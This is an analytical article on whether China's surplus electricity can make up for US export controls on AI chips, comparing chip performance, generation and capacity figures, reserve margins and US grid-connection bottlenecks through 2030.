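# Can abundant electricity make up for restricted AI chips? China, the United States and the reach of AI rules

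## The argument that electricity can make up for weaker chips

The offset argument is that a country with abundant electricity can make up for weaker AI chips by running more of them. People usually make this argument about China. According to *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026), China generated 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025. However, US-led export controls have limited Chinese companies' access to the fastest AI chips since October 2022.

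If the argument is right, the restrictions give the United States less of a lead than officials in Washington intend. Any AI regime (national or international rules that limit or monitor AI development) that relies on tracking the best chips would also be weaker, because a developer could reach the same result with untracked chips.

### Chips, power and buildings

An AI data center needs chips, electricity and a building. The chips are accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910C, which are processors designed for the arithmetic used in AI models. Operators install thousands of them, link them with a fast network so that they can share a task, and supply power for computing and cooling. The power drawn by the computing equipment alone is called IT power.

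Developers use AI chips to train models and to run them. During training, the chips adjust billions of numerical settings over weeks or months. They exchange results throughout, so training works best with many chips close together. Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, means answering users' requests. These requests are largely independent, so an operator can spread them over many sites. The computing power behind a leading training run has grown by an average factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Running models also takes a great deal of computing power, since an operator needs more chips to run more copies of a model at once.

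Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit. One H100-equivalent (H100e) is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a chip half as fast counts as 0.5 H100e. US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Both measures use peak speed, which chips fall short of by differing amounts in real use. The Ascend 910C's peak speed is close to the H100's, but McGuire reports that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek concluded it performs only 60 percent as well.

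Two features of manufacturing explain much of the gap between Chinese and American chips. The first is the process node, a generation of chipmaking technology named in nanometers (nm). A smaller number usually means more transistors in the same area and more calculations per watt. China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, had not advanced beyond 7 nm at the time of McGuire's analysis. Nvidia's last 7 nm AI chip was the A100, released in 2020. The second is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. A processor cannot calculate while it waits for data, whatever its rated speed. Memory speed matters most when a large model is producing text, because the chip has to read the model's settings from memory repeatedly.

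Total computing power is the number of chips at work multiplied by the speed of each. The number at work can't exceed the number the country owns, the number its power can run or the number its buildings can hold:

total = speed per chip × the smallest of (chips owned, chips the power can run, chips the buildings can hold)

The smallest of the three is the binding constraint, and adding more of the other two changes nothing. In an invented example, two countries have all the buildings they need. Country A has strong chips of 1 H100e each, and country B has weak ones of 0.4 H100e each. Each chip draws one kilowatt.

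| Case | Power for AI | Chips owned | Chips the power could run | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1 GW | 1.2 million | 1 million | 1,000,000 |
| Country B | 5 GW | 0.5 million | 5 million | 200,000 |
| Country B with twice the power | 10 GW | 0.5 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Country B with five times the chips | 5 GW | 2.5 million | 5 million | 1,000,000 |

Country A doesn't have enough power to run 200,000 of its chips. Country B has spare power but too few chips, so doubling its power would add no computing capacity. The offset argument works if country B gets 2.5 million weak chips. It would then match country A's computing capacity, using 2.5 GW to country A's 1 GW, and it has enough power to cover the difference. Country A couldn't do the same with weak chips because it lacks the power to run them.

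### The chip restrictions

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022 and tightened them a year later, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another US think tank, recounts in *Balancing the Ledger*. The 2022 controls barred exports to China of chips at least as capable as the A100. Nvidia then designed slower models for Chinese buyers, the A800 and H800, and the 2023 revision covered those too, according to a timeline by Caixin Global (2025); in December 2024 BIS added HBM and 24 types of chipmaking equipment. Policy loosened on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which matches the H100 in speed and has more memory bandwidth. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, officials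 judge applications for chips below 21,000 TPP case by case instead of presuming denial, and exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of the volume shipped to US customers. Beijing also required import licenses, and the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent only in August 2026, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped these shipments after $2.4 billion of sales, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Two days later BIS extended its controls to rented computing power. Exporters now need a license for chips bound for any data center worldwide that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU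 Remote Access* (2026). That is the combined speed of about 760 H100s.

### Five premises and two conclusions

Few of the people who make the offset argument spell it out in full. In full it needs five premises:

1. China has power to spare, and adds it faster than the United States does.
2. That power reaches finished data centers quickly.
3. Many weak chips can do the work of fewer strong ones.
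4. The extra cost of running weak chips is bearable.
5. China can get enough weak chips.

These claims lead to the conclusions that energy offsets the chip restrictions and that rules that depend on controlling the best chips cover too little.

The first conclusion depends on all five premises. Surplus power in Inner Mongolia can't run chips unless a line connects it to a data center, and a million connected chips are of limited use for training unless the network can make them work as one machine. The premises also depend on one another. If it takes two weak chips to replace a strong one, China needs twice as many chips as its rival and perhaps twice the power. If it takes ten, China needs ten times as many chips, and both the electricity bill and the demands on Chinese factories grow with the number. Evidence that weak chips are weaker than their specifications suggest therefore counts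 against the premises on cost and supply as well as the one on substitution.

The second conclusion requires less, because a state that wants to evade an AI regime doesn't have to match the total computing power of the United States. It needs only enough for the project the regime is meant to catch, which might be a single large training run. China could fall far short of the American total and still have that much. The restrictions already cover memory and chipmaking machines as well as the best chips, and an AI regime could do the same.

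### Who makes the argument

Much of what people cite for this argument is a narrower claim, that the United States is short of power. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 series of essays on the race to build human-level AI, included a chart in which American power supply stayed flat for four decades while China's rose past it. OpenAI's policy paper *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) called this contrast an "Electron Gap." The company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), used the phrase in a letter to the White House that October. He wrote that China had added 429 GW of power capacity in 2024 and the United States 51 GW, and he asked for a national target of adding 100 GW a year.

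OpenAI's policy paper lists advanced chips, data, energy and talent as separate resources, all of them necessary, and the letter presents a shortage of electricity as a threat to the United States' lead. OpenAI did not contend that power replaces chips. It was describing country A in the example above. It was also asking for help with its own costs, including faster permits and a tax credit that would extend to AI data centers.

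Elon Musk goes further, calling electrical power the "limiting factor" for AI at Davos in January 2026 and predicting that companies would soon be making "more chips than we can turn on", as Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk warns the U.S. could soon be producing more chips*. On a podcast the same month he forecast that China would "far exceed the rest of the world" in AI computing power, according to the financial news site investingLive. Musk reasons that chip output is growing exponentially while electricity output outside China is almost flat, a point he repeated on the podcast Cheeky Pint. That may well describe the American position, but it applies poorly to China. US controls bar Chinese companies from having advanced AI chips made at the Taiwanese factories that supply Nvidia, so most of the surplus Musk expects would pile up in other countries. His case that China will have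 the chips it needs rests on a forecast that the Chinese will "figure out" how to make them.

Lin Boqiang, who heads an energy policy institute at Xiamen University, told the state-owned newspaper China Daily that China's energy surge "is intended to offset" the American export controls. He said only that cheap power that China can deploy quickly "may provide a critical workaround" to the chip sanctions. *Electricity may shift balance of power in AI race* (Zheng, 2026), the article that quotes him, cites no government document as evidence of the intention he describes. It covers transformers and grid investment at length but gives no figures for how many chips Chinese factories produce.

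Jensen Huang made the fullest version of this argument while he was Nvidia's chief executive. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race", and pointed to the energy subsidies Beijing used to encourage companies to run Chinese chips. Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025) reported that he softened this later the same day, saying China was "nanoseconds behind America". In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang said that AI is a parallel computing problem, meaning that many processors can share the work, so China can put together four or ten times as many chips. "When you have an abundance of energy, it makes up for chips," he said. He argued that American companies care about performance per watt because they are short of power, and that old chips are good enough where power is nearly free. He added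 that Chinese 7 nm chips are "essentially Hopper", the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, and that Huawei had shipped "millions" of them.

Huang touched on all five premises in a few minutes, but supported some better than others. Nvidia did not make Hopper chips at 7 nm, so the comparison overstates SMIC's process, even if Huawei's best chip has similar listed specifications. He also said that China has data centers "sitting completely empty, fully powered". If so, that is good evidence for the premises about power and construction. But it counts against the premise about chip supply, since an operator with a powered hall and access to plenty of chips would normally fill it. Huang also has a commercial stake, because Nvidia wants to sell to China and the restrictions are easier to oppose if they achieve nothing.

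### Who disputes it

The research group Epoch AI disputed the argument for both countries in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025). It expects power shortages to delay American data centers by months rather than years. Chips in a leading data center cost roughly ten times as much as power, so a company that can afford the chips will pay extra for electricity if it must, whether from gas turbines on site or from solar panels with batteries. For China, Epoch AI argues that the deficit in the number and quality of chips would remain "even with unlimited power capacity", as in the case of country B with its power doubled. This point would hold even if Epoch AI is too optimistic about American gas turbines.

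McGuire counts electricity generation among the fields in which China equals or surpasses the United States, but he objects to the argument on the grounds of chip supply. He writes that Huawei's stated strategy is to make up in quantity what its chips lack in quality. He estimates that, even on generous assumptions, the total computing power of Huawei's 2025 output was about 5 percent of Nvidia's. The comparison leaves out Huawei's Chinese competitors and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. McGuire wrote to defend the export controls, days after Trump loosened them, but his method is the right one for the question because it multiplies chip speed by quantity instead of looking at either alone.

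Patel pressed Huang on the same weakness. He granted, for the sake of argument, that China will eventually out-manufacture everyone, but said the restrictions might still matter if AI models become able to carry out serious cyberattacks in the next few years. A lead of even a few months would then let American companies find and repair the flaws in their software first. On this view, Musk's forecast and McGuire's estimate can both be right, since they concern different years.

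Huang replied that China already has enough computing power for the dangers Patel had in mind: "They've already reached that threshold and beyond." Patel answered that there is no threshold, because any additional computing power lets a developer train a better model or run more copies of it. If Huang is right about the threshold, an AI regime built around the best chips already has a gap, even if Chinese factories never catch up. But Patel's answer is stronger on the contest over total computing power. In that contest, China's spare electricity strengthens the case for withholding chips, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. A country with empty data centers that already have power can use every chip it imports immediately.

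## How much electricity China and the United States generate and add

China generates 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States, and in 2025 it added ten times as much generating capacity. Both figures support the first premise of the offset argument, that China has spare power and adds capacity faster. But neither figure measures how much power China has left over on summer evenings, when demand peaks and data centers still need to run.

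### Capacity, generation and firm capacity

Nameplate capacity is the most power a plant can produce at one moment, in gigawatts (GW). Generation is the electricity it produces over a period, in terawatt-hours (TWh). One gigawatt of capacity running at full power all year would generate 8.76 TWh. Plants generate less than this, and the share of the maximum that a plant does generate is its capacity factor. Firm capacity is the part of nameplate capacity that grid operators can rely on when demand peaks. A solar farm of any size has no firm capacity after sunset unless it has batteries. A coal plant that is idle for most of the year generates little electricity, but nearly all of its capacity is firm.

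China had 3,891 GW of nameplate capacity at the end of 2025 and generated 10,575 TWh during the year, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The United States generated 4,430 TWh that year, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) article *U.S. electricity generation in 2025 hit a record, again* (Peterson, 2026). It had 1,272 GW of capacity, according to data from the research group Global Energy Monitor in Gas Processing News' *China's epic renewables boom lifts it into rare clean capacity club*. China therefore had about 3.1 times as much capacity as the United States and generated about 2.4 times as much electricity.

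China's lead in generation is smaller than its lead in capacity because much of its capacity is wind and solar. These made up 47.3 percent of its capacity in 2025 but only 22 percent of its output, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). Chinese plants averaged about 1,207 GW of output over the year, or 31 percent of their nameplate capacity, while American plants averaged about 506 GW, or 40 percent.

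The capacity ratio also depends on the source. Global Energy Monitor counts only 2,914 GW in China, mainly because it leaves out small solar installations such as rooftop panels. By its figures for both countries, China has 2.3 times as much capacity as the United States.

### What the 2025 additions can generate

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, and since 2021 it has added more than the United States has built in its history, according to Bloomberg's *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk as Key to AI* (2026). The United States added 53 GW, the most since 2002, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). EIA had earlier projected 64 GW.

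These totals don't cover the same things. The American additions include 15 GW of batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it. The Chinese total excludes batteries but includes rooftop solar, which EIA leaves out because it counts only utility-scale plants.

Multiplying the additions by capacity factors gives a fairer comparison. The Chinese additions in the table below come from the year-end totals and growth rates in the statistical communiqué. They are net of closures, so they total slightly less than 543 GW. The Chinese capacity factors come from *2026年电力行业分析* (2026), a review of the power industry by the Chinese credit-rating agency 联合资信. Solar plants, for example, ran for the equivalent of 1,088 hours at full power out of the year's 8,760. The American capacity factors are round numbers typical of recent years. EIA gives exact 2025 additions for solar and batteries, but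 the split of the remaining 10.8 GW is an estimate.

| Source | China: added (GW) | Capacity factor | Average output (GW) | US: added (GW) | Capacity factor | Average output (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 314 | 12% | 39 | 27.2 | 24% | 6.5 |
| Wind | 119 | 23% | 27 | 5.5 | 34% | 1.9 |
| Coal, gas and other | 91 | 47% | 43 | 5.3 | 50% | 2.7 |
| Hydropower | 13 | 38% | 5 | – | – | – |
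| Nuclear | 2 | 89% | 1 | – | – | – |
| Batteries | not counted | – | – | 15 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 539 | | 115 | 53 | | 11 |

In both countries, the average output of the added capacity is about a fifth of its nameplate rating, so China still adds about ten times as much as the United States. A gigawatt of Chinese solar generates half as much as a gigawatt of American solar, but the American additions include batteries, which offset this difference because they count as capacity but generate no electricity. Changing the assumed capacity factor for American gas plants raises or lowers the ratio by about one.

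If the new Chinese plants ran all year at these rates, they would generate about 1,010 TWh, nearly a quarter of US generation. The actual rise in generation was much less lopsided, at about 484 TWh in China and 121 TWh in the United States in 2025, a ratio of four to one.

Timing explains some of the difference, since a wind farm that opens in December adds almost nothing to that year's total. Coal explains most of it. China's solar output rose by 334 TWh, close to what the table implies, but output from thermal plants, which mostly burn coal, fell by about 45 TWh even though their capacity grew by 6.3 percent. Power plants generate only what customers use. Chinese consumption grew by 5 percent, and extra wind and solar power covered nearly all of that, so the new coal plants did not add to total generation. In the United States, generation rose by more than the new plants could have supplied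 in a full year, so older plants must have generated more too.

China's thermal plants ran for 232 fewer hours on average in 2025 than in 2024. If they had run for as long as the year before, China could have generated about 357 TWh more electricity, but it would have burned more coal. Coal plants are also running less worldwide. Lempriere (2026) reported in *New coal plants hit '10-year' global high in 2025* that developers added nearly 100 GW of coal plants that year while the global coal fleet generated less electricity.

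### A slower year in China and a faster one in the United States

China added generating capacity more slowly in 2026 than in 2025. It had 4,160 GW at the end of October 2026, according to National Energy Administration figures in 第一财经's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). That was an increase of about 270 GW in ten months. In the first eleven months of 2025, China added roughly 445 GW, according to Xu and Wong's *The AI boom needs electricity, but Western grids are strained*.

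China's capacity is still growing faster than use. Total capacity in October was 10.9 percent higher than a year earlier, but generation by the country's larger producers rose only 1.8 percent in the first ten months. The generation figure understates growth because it omits small producers. The average plant ran for 2,406 hours over the same ten months, 214 fewer than a year before.

American developers planned to add 86 GW in 2026, which would be a record. Solar makes up half of that and batteries 28 percent, while new gas plants make up only 6.3 GW. The China Electricity Council, an industry association, expected China to add more than 400 GW that year. If both forecasts hold, China's additions will fall from ten times America's to less than five times. American developers may well add less than planned, as they did in 2025.

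American generation is growing more slowly than these plans might suggest. EIA expects it to rise 2.7 percent in 2026 and 1.2 percent in 2027 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027*, 2026). The agency also expects the power sector to install more than 26 GW of batteries in 2027 (Walton, *As coal burn declines, rising power demand will be primarily met by renewables*, 2026). Batteries don't add to annual generation, but they can supply power for a few hours at peak demand, when American grids have the least power to spare.

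### Forecasts to 2030

Official Chinese targets imply an even slower pace. In the power system plan for 2026 to 2030, *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划* (2026), China's economic planning agency and its energy administration set a target of 5,400 GW of capacity by 2030, about 1,510 GW more than in 2025. In its base case, BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research arm, expects China to add over 3,400 GW in five years, more than twice the increase in the official plan and almost six times as much as the United States.

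The plan implies additions of about 300 GW a year, and BloombergNEF's forecast implies about 680 GW. China added 543 GW in its record year, so the plan would mean a sharp slowdown and the forecast a further acceleration. The planners describe the 5,400 GW target as indicative, not binding, and ask for "more than" 2,800 GW of wind and solar, so their total is closer to a minimum than to a prediction. BloombergNEF's base case, the Economic Transition Scenario, rests mainly on what each technology costs.

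Differences in definition explain less of the gap. The planners' total leaves out batteries, which would add about 164 GW, and subtracts plants that close. Even with generous allowances for both, a gap of well over 1,000 GW remains. If China added 400 GW every year, as the China Electricity Council expected for 2026, it would add about 2,000 GW by 2030, more than the plan but far less than BloombergNEF's forecast.

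Which forecast is right matters less to a data center operator, because most of the capacity China adds cannot be relied on to supply power whenever it is needed. The Council expected the 400 GW added in 2026 to provide only about 100 GW of effective capacity, roughly equal to the growth in peak demand, according to 廖's *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告* (2026). On that estimate, China's spare capacity at peak demand did not grow in 2026, even though it added several times as much capacity as the United States.

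### How much of China's reserve is firm

A grid's reserve margin is its capacity beyond peak demand, as a percentage of that peak. The most often cited figures for China come from David Fishman, an electricity consultant in Shanghai. He said that China's national reserve margin has never fallen below 80 to 100 percent, while regional grids in the United States typically run at about 15 percent (Roytburg, 2025, *AI experts return from China stunned*). He concluded that China can treat AI data centers as a way to "soak up oversupply."

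A rough calculation suggests that Fishman's figure for China includes a lot of capacity that isn't firm. China's demand peaked at about 1,500 GW in the summer of 2025, and its year-end capacity of 3,891 GW exceeds that by 159 percent. Without solar, which generates nothing after dark, the margin falls to 79 percent. Without wind as well, it falls to 37 percent. The remaining capacity is mostly coal plants and dams. Some of the coal plants will be under repair at any time, and dams produce less when rivers are low.

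The Chinese government's figure is lower still. The power system plan includes an indicator of national supply adequacy, which was below 1.1 in 2025 and must rise above 1.1 by 2030. Unlike the target for total capacity, this one is binding. The planners don't define the indicator, but if it means dependable supply divided by peak demand, as its name suggests, China's firm margin was less than 10 percent.

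The American 15 percent is closer to a firm margin, because grid operators discount wind, solar and unreliable plants before they calculate it. By nameplate capacity, the United States has a margin of 67 percent, with 1,272 GW of plants for a summer peak of about 760 GW. China's margin is larger by nameplate capacity, but probably not by firm capacity.

China's recent shortages support the same conclusion. Blackouts and rationing hit several regions between 2020 and 2022, the first on a large scale in more than a decade. If Fishman is right about the margin, they happened while China had nearly twice the capacity it needed. China had enough plants in 2021 and 2022, but too few of them could run. In 2021, coal became scarce and expensive, and generators could not pass the full cost on to their customers. In 2022, a drought cut hydropower in Sichuan during a heat wave.

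Supply has been stable since then, partly because China went back to building coal plants. Analysts expected it to add more than 80 GW of coal power in 2025, according to S&P Global's *China approves 25 GW of new coal power projects in H1 2025* (2025). These plants are the best support for Fishman's broader argument. He told Roytburg that China could run idle coal plants if demand from AI grew faster than renewable supply. The thermal fleet works at 47 percent of its capacity, so it has plenty of room to generate more for most of the year. But the Council expected tight supply in parts of southwestern, central and eastern China in the summer of 2026, with power from other provinces covering most of the shortfall.

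In the most cited forecast of spare power, Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, three times what all the world's data centers will need, as Murtaugh (2025) reported in *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US*. The official plan implies a smaller figure. Planners want large users to be able to cut peak demand by more than 100 GW, or over 5 percent, by 2030, which suggests a peak of around 2,000 GW. At an adequacy ratio of 1.1, China would have about 200 GW to spare, half of Goldman's estimate, and grid operators must keep some of that for breakdowns.

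Goldman is much more pessimistic about the United States. Its analysts found that eight of the 13 American regional grids were already at or below critical levels of spare capacity. PJM, the grid operator whose territory includes the data centers of northern Virginia, buys capacity years ahead at auction. In its auction for 2028/2029, it bought 6.8 GW less than it needs for reliability, according to EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation* (2026).

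### What data centers use

Goldman Sachs estimates that data centers use about 6 percent of American electricity, or around 265 TWh a year (an average of 30 GW). The United States has 44 percent of the world's data center capacity and China has about a quarter. If Chinese data centers use as much electricity per unit of capacity as American ones, they use about 150 TWh a year, less than 1.5 percent of what China generates.

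Forecasts of how much electricity Chinese data centers will use in 2030 differ by a factor of two. BloombergNEF expects them to take 2 percent of the country's electricity by then, against almost 7 percent for data centers in the United States. Researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology expect 526 TWh, which they put at 4.8 percent of China's total, according to China Daily's *China's strong power capacity fuels AI boom* (2026). Their percentage looks too high, because it implies that China will use about 10,950 TWh in 2030, a level the China Electricity Council expected it to reach in 2026. If national consumption grows by 5 percent a year, 526 TWh would be about 4 percent of the total, and BloombergNEF's 2 percent would be about 265 TWh.

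Other users will compete for the spare power. In *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, the International Energy Agency expects world demand to grow by 3.6 percent a year through 2030 and lists industry, electric vehicles, air conditioning and data centers as causes. The competition is stronger in China, where BloombergNEF attributes only 6 percent of the growth in demand between 2024 and 2030 to data centers, compared with 38 percent in the United States. AI alone is therefore unlikely to strain the Chinese system, but factories and cars will absorb most of the electricity China adds.

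If weak chips forced Chinese companies to use twice the 526 TWh that the higher Chinese forecast projects for 2030, they would need another 60 GW around the clock. The plants that China added in 2025 alone can generate almost twice that on average. Its existing thermal plants could also supply the extra electricity by running about 340 more hours a year, which is less than one and a half times the drop in their running hours in 2025.

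Meeting the same demand at the peak would be harder, because 60 GW is nearly a third of the 200 GW margin that the official plan implies. China would have to build more coal plants or batteries, or data center operators would have to pause some of their work for a few hours on the hottest evenings.

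## Whether the grid can deliver that power to data centers

In the United States, developers of large data centers often wait years for a grid connection, even where power plants have spare capacity for most of the year. China's main difficulty is that its best wind and solar sites are far from its largest cities.

### How an American data center gets connected

Grid engineers call a customer's demand a load. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, proposes to count a single commercial or industrial site as a large load if its peak demand is at least 50 MW, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). New AI sites are far bigger, now reaching 1 to 4 GW each, according to Morgan Stanley's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* (2026).

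The details differ between utilities, but the process usually has five steps. RMI, a US energy research group, describes the later ones in detail.

1. The developer applies to the local utility and states how much power the site will need, and when.
2. The utility models the grid with the new load on it, to find which lines and substations would be overloaded. This is the system impact study.
3. Engineers design the necessary upgrades in enough detail to build them, and estimate the cost and schedule. This is the facilities study.
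4. The developer signs an interconnection agreement and often has to post a large financial security.
5. The utility obtains permits, orders equipment, builds the upgrades and switches on the supply.

Utilities used to manage these steps alone, whatever the size of the load. ESIG (2026), an association of grid specialists, argues that this is no longer enough, because a very large data center affects the whole regional grid and all the planners involved need the same data and models. PJM, northern Virginia's grid operator, has no queue for loads. It relies on utilities to report the large customers they expect, according to PJM (2026).

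New power plants face a long queue to connect to the grid. At the start of 2025, the queue held more than twice the capacity of all existing American plants, as 龙 wrote in *摩根士丹利：电力短缺正成为AI的核心瓶颈*, an article on Morgan Stanley's research. A grid operator can't promise data centers power at peak times unless enough plants are connected.

Many requests for grid power will never become buildings, because developers can ask for power in several places and build in only one. Texas had more than 474 GW of pending requests in August 2026, about 90 percent of them tied to data centers, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘Capital alone no longer clears a site’*. That is more than three-fifths of US summer peak demand. Utilities still have to study the speculative requests, which delays the serious ones. PJM now requires utilities to ask customers whether they have applied elsewhere, and the Texas grid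 operator, ERCOT, is switching to studying requests in groups, beginning with "Batch Zero", as UT Austin's *UT Symposium on Large Loads Report, Phase 3* describes.

### Where projects wait

Morgan Stanley estimates that the wait for a grid connection is five to seven years in some regions. CSIS's *Large Load Reform* puts the maximum at seven years. Connection studies take about two years in PJM, and much of the remaining time goes on permits, equipment and construction. Epoch AI mentions one transmission line that needed approval from 1,700 landowners.

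Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between power plants, transmission lines and customers, have become slow to obtain. Delivery takes an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer, according to 龙, and 144 weeks for a unit that connects a power plant to the grid. Before the pandemic, both took 12 to 16 weeks. The United States may also be short of about 300,000 electricians over the next decade.

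Developers who want to avoid the grid by generating power on site will often need gas turbines, which are also scarce. GE Vernova, one of the three largest makers, had a backlog of 116 GW in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). The company plans to build 24 GW a year by 2028, and at that rate the backlog would take almost five years to fill.

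These waits overlap, so adding them together would exaggerate the total; the opening date depends on whichever ends last. For example, a developer can order transformers while the utility is still doing its studies, though the developer risks paying for equipment it can't use.

### Forecasts of a shortfall

In the most cited forecast, from November 2025, Morgan Stanley projected a power shortfall of 44 GW for American data centers through 2028, according to Investing.com's *Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power* (2025). That figure excluded "time-to-power solutions," the bank's term for sources such as on-site turbines that bypass the usual grid connection. The bank also projected a shortfall of about 13 GW, or as much as 20 percent of what data centers need, which appears to be the gap that would remain after counting those sources.

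The bank has since revised its estimate several times. The October 2026 figures below come from EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026) and 金融界's *大摩：美国AI供电缺口或达77GW 有望催生2400亿美元市场* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Period | Shortfall | Workarounds included? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | through 2028 | 44 GW | no | Investing.com |
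| November 2025 | through 2028 | 13 GW, up to 20% of need | apparently | Investing.com |
| February 2026 | by 2028 | 49 GW out of 74 GW | not stated | Morgan Stanley |
| August 2026 | 2026–2028 | 38 GW | no | Lichtenberg |
| October 2026 | by 2028 | 32 GW, 34% of need | yes | EconoTimes |
| October 2026 | by 2029 | 72 GW | yes | EconoTimes |
| October 2026 | 2026–2029 | 77 GW out of 160 GW | only equipment already bought | 金融界 |

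The 32 GW gap is better compared with the 13 GW figure than with the 44 GW one, because it already accounts for the workarounds. If 13 GW was 20 percent of the need, developers wanted about 65 GW and could expect to get 52 GW. By October 2026 they wanted about 94 GW and could expect 62 GW. The gap therefore widened because expected supply rose by about 10 GW in a year while demand rose by almost three times as much.

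Morgan Stanley presents the 77 GW shortfall as a potential market for companies that sell on-site power equipment. It expects some developers to buy this equipment and others to build later, so the shortfall doesn't mean that 77 GW of finished data centers will have no power. *Powering AI*, by McKinsey, a consultancy that advises power companies, also finds a short-term shortfall likely.

### New federal and regional rules

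In October 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, directed FERC to speed up connections for large loads. FERC has since pushed grid operators to offer more kinds of service. The usual kind is firm, meaning the operator plans enough lines and power plants to supply the customer even at peak demand. Non-firm service is available sooner because the customer agrees to use less, or nothing, when the grid is short of capacity.

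In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to offer four options to data centers beside power plants, as the law firm Foley & Lardner explains in *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. One is a temporary non-firm service for customers who want firm power but can accept interruptions until the utility finishes its upgrades. Under another, a data center with its own generation can reserve a fixed amount of grid power, so PJM doesn't have to plan for its full demand.

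In January 2026 FERC accepted a plan from Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, to support decisions on large loads within 90 days. In June FERC approved a service under which large loads can receive non-firm power for up to seven years while the utility builds the upgrades needed for firm service. The seven-year limit suggests how long those upgrades can take.

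On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large loads or propose better ones. In PJM, one of the six, the capacity auction for 2027/2028 fell 6.6 GW short of the reliability requirement, and PJM projects up to about 30 GW of data center growth between 2025 and 2030 (FERC, 2026). FERC approved a fast track for new power plants in PJM, but it covers at most ten projects a year and expires at the end of 2027. Ten projects of the minimum size, 250 MW each, would add only 2.5 GW.

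PJM also wanted the power to curtail large loads that had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that plan on 9 October, on the grounds that it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM filed a new proposal on 16 November, under which it would study power plants and large loads together, require money from developers earlier, and cut the study time from two years to one (PJM, 2026). It asked FERC to decide within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. The other operators' filings focused on flexible loads, rules for customers who bring their own capacity, and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

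John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large electricity buyers, argues that PJM's proposal would create a combined "mega queue" that slows both new power plants and new customers (Miller's *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, 2026). Even if PJM is right, its proposal would save about a year. PJM acknowledges that its planners control only how fast they study projects. A faster study would not help a developer whose transformer is due in 2029.

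### Epoch AI's case that power is a weaker constraint

Epoch AI's forecast that power will delay American data centers by months instead of years depends on ways around this process. Epoch AI assumes that AI will need 100 GW by 2030, above its likely range of 30 to 80 GW. It also argues that US power supply was flat for decades because demand was flat, not because Americans had forgotten how to build power plants. Electricity prices barely rose faster than inflation over the past twenty years, and they would have climbed if demand had exceeded what the country could build.

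Gas is the main source of new power in the United States. According to Epoch AI, GE Vernova and Siemens plan to produce more than 200 GW of gas turbines worldwide by 2030, not counting Mitsubishi Heavy's production. The United States provided about 40 percent of GE Vernova's revenue and 20 percent of Siemens's. If it took the same shares of their turbines, it would get about 70 GW between 2026 and 2030. Grid planners count on only about 80 percent of gas capacity at peak demand, so that would be less than 60 GW of dependable power for all American customers. AI companies would have to outbid other buyers for turbines if gas alone were to cover their needs.

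Developers may well pay more to get power sooner. Epoch AI says they already buy smaller turbines derived from jet engines, which can cost over 50 percent more than the most efficient gas plants but take 18 to 24 months from order to operation instead of 36 to 48. Elon Musk's company xAI rented turbines before it had a grid connection, ran some before it had permits, and imported a gas plant. Morgan Stanley puts the market for 120 GW of on-site equipment at $240 billion, or $2 billion per gigawatt, while Epoch AI uses a cost of $30 billion per gigawatt for a whole data center. A developer who has committed $30 billion would therefore lose more by leaving the chips idle for a year than by paying double for generators.

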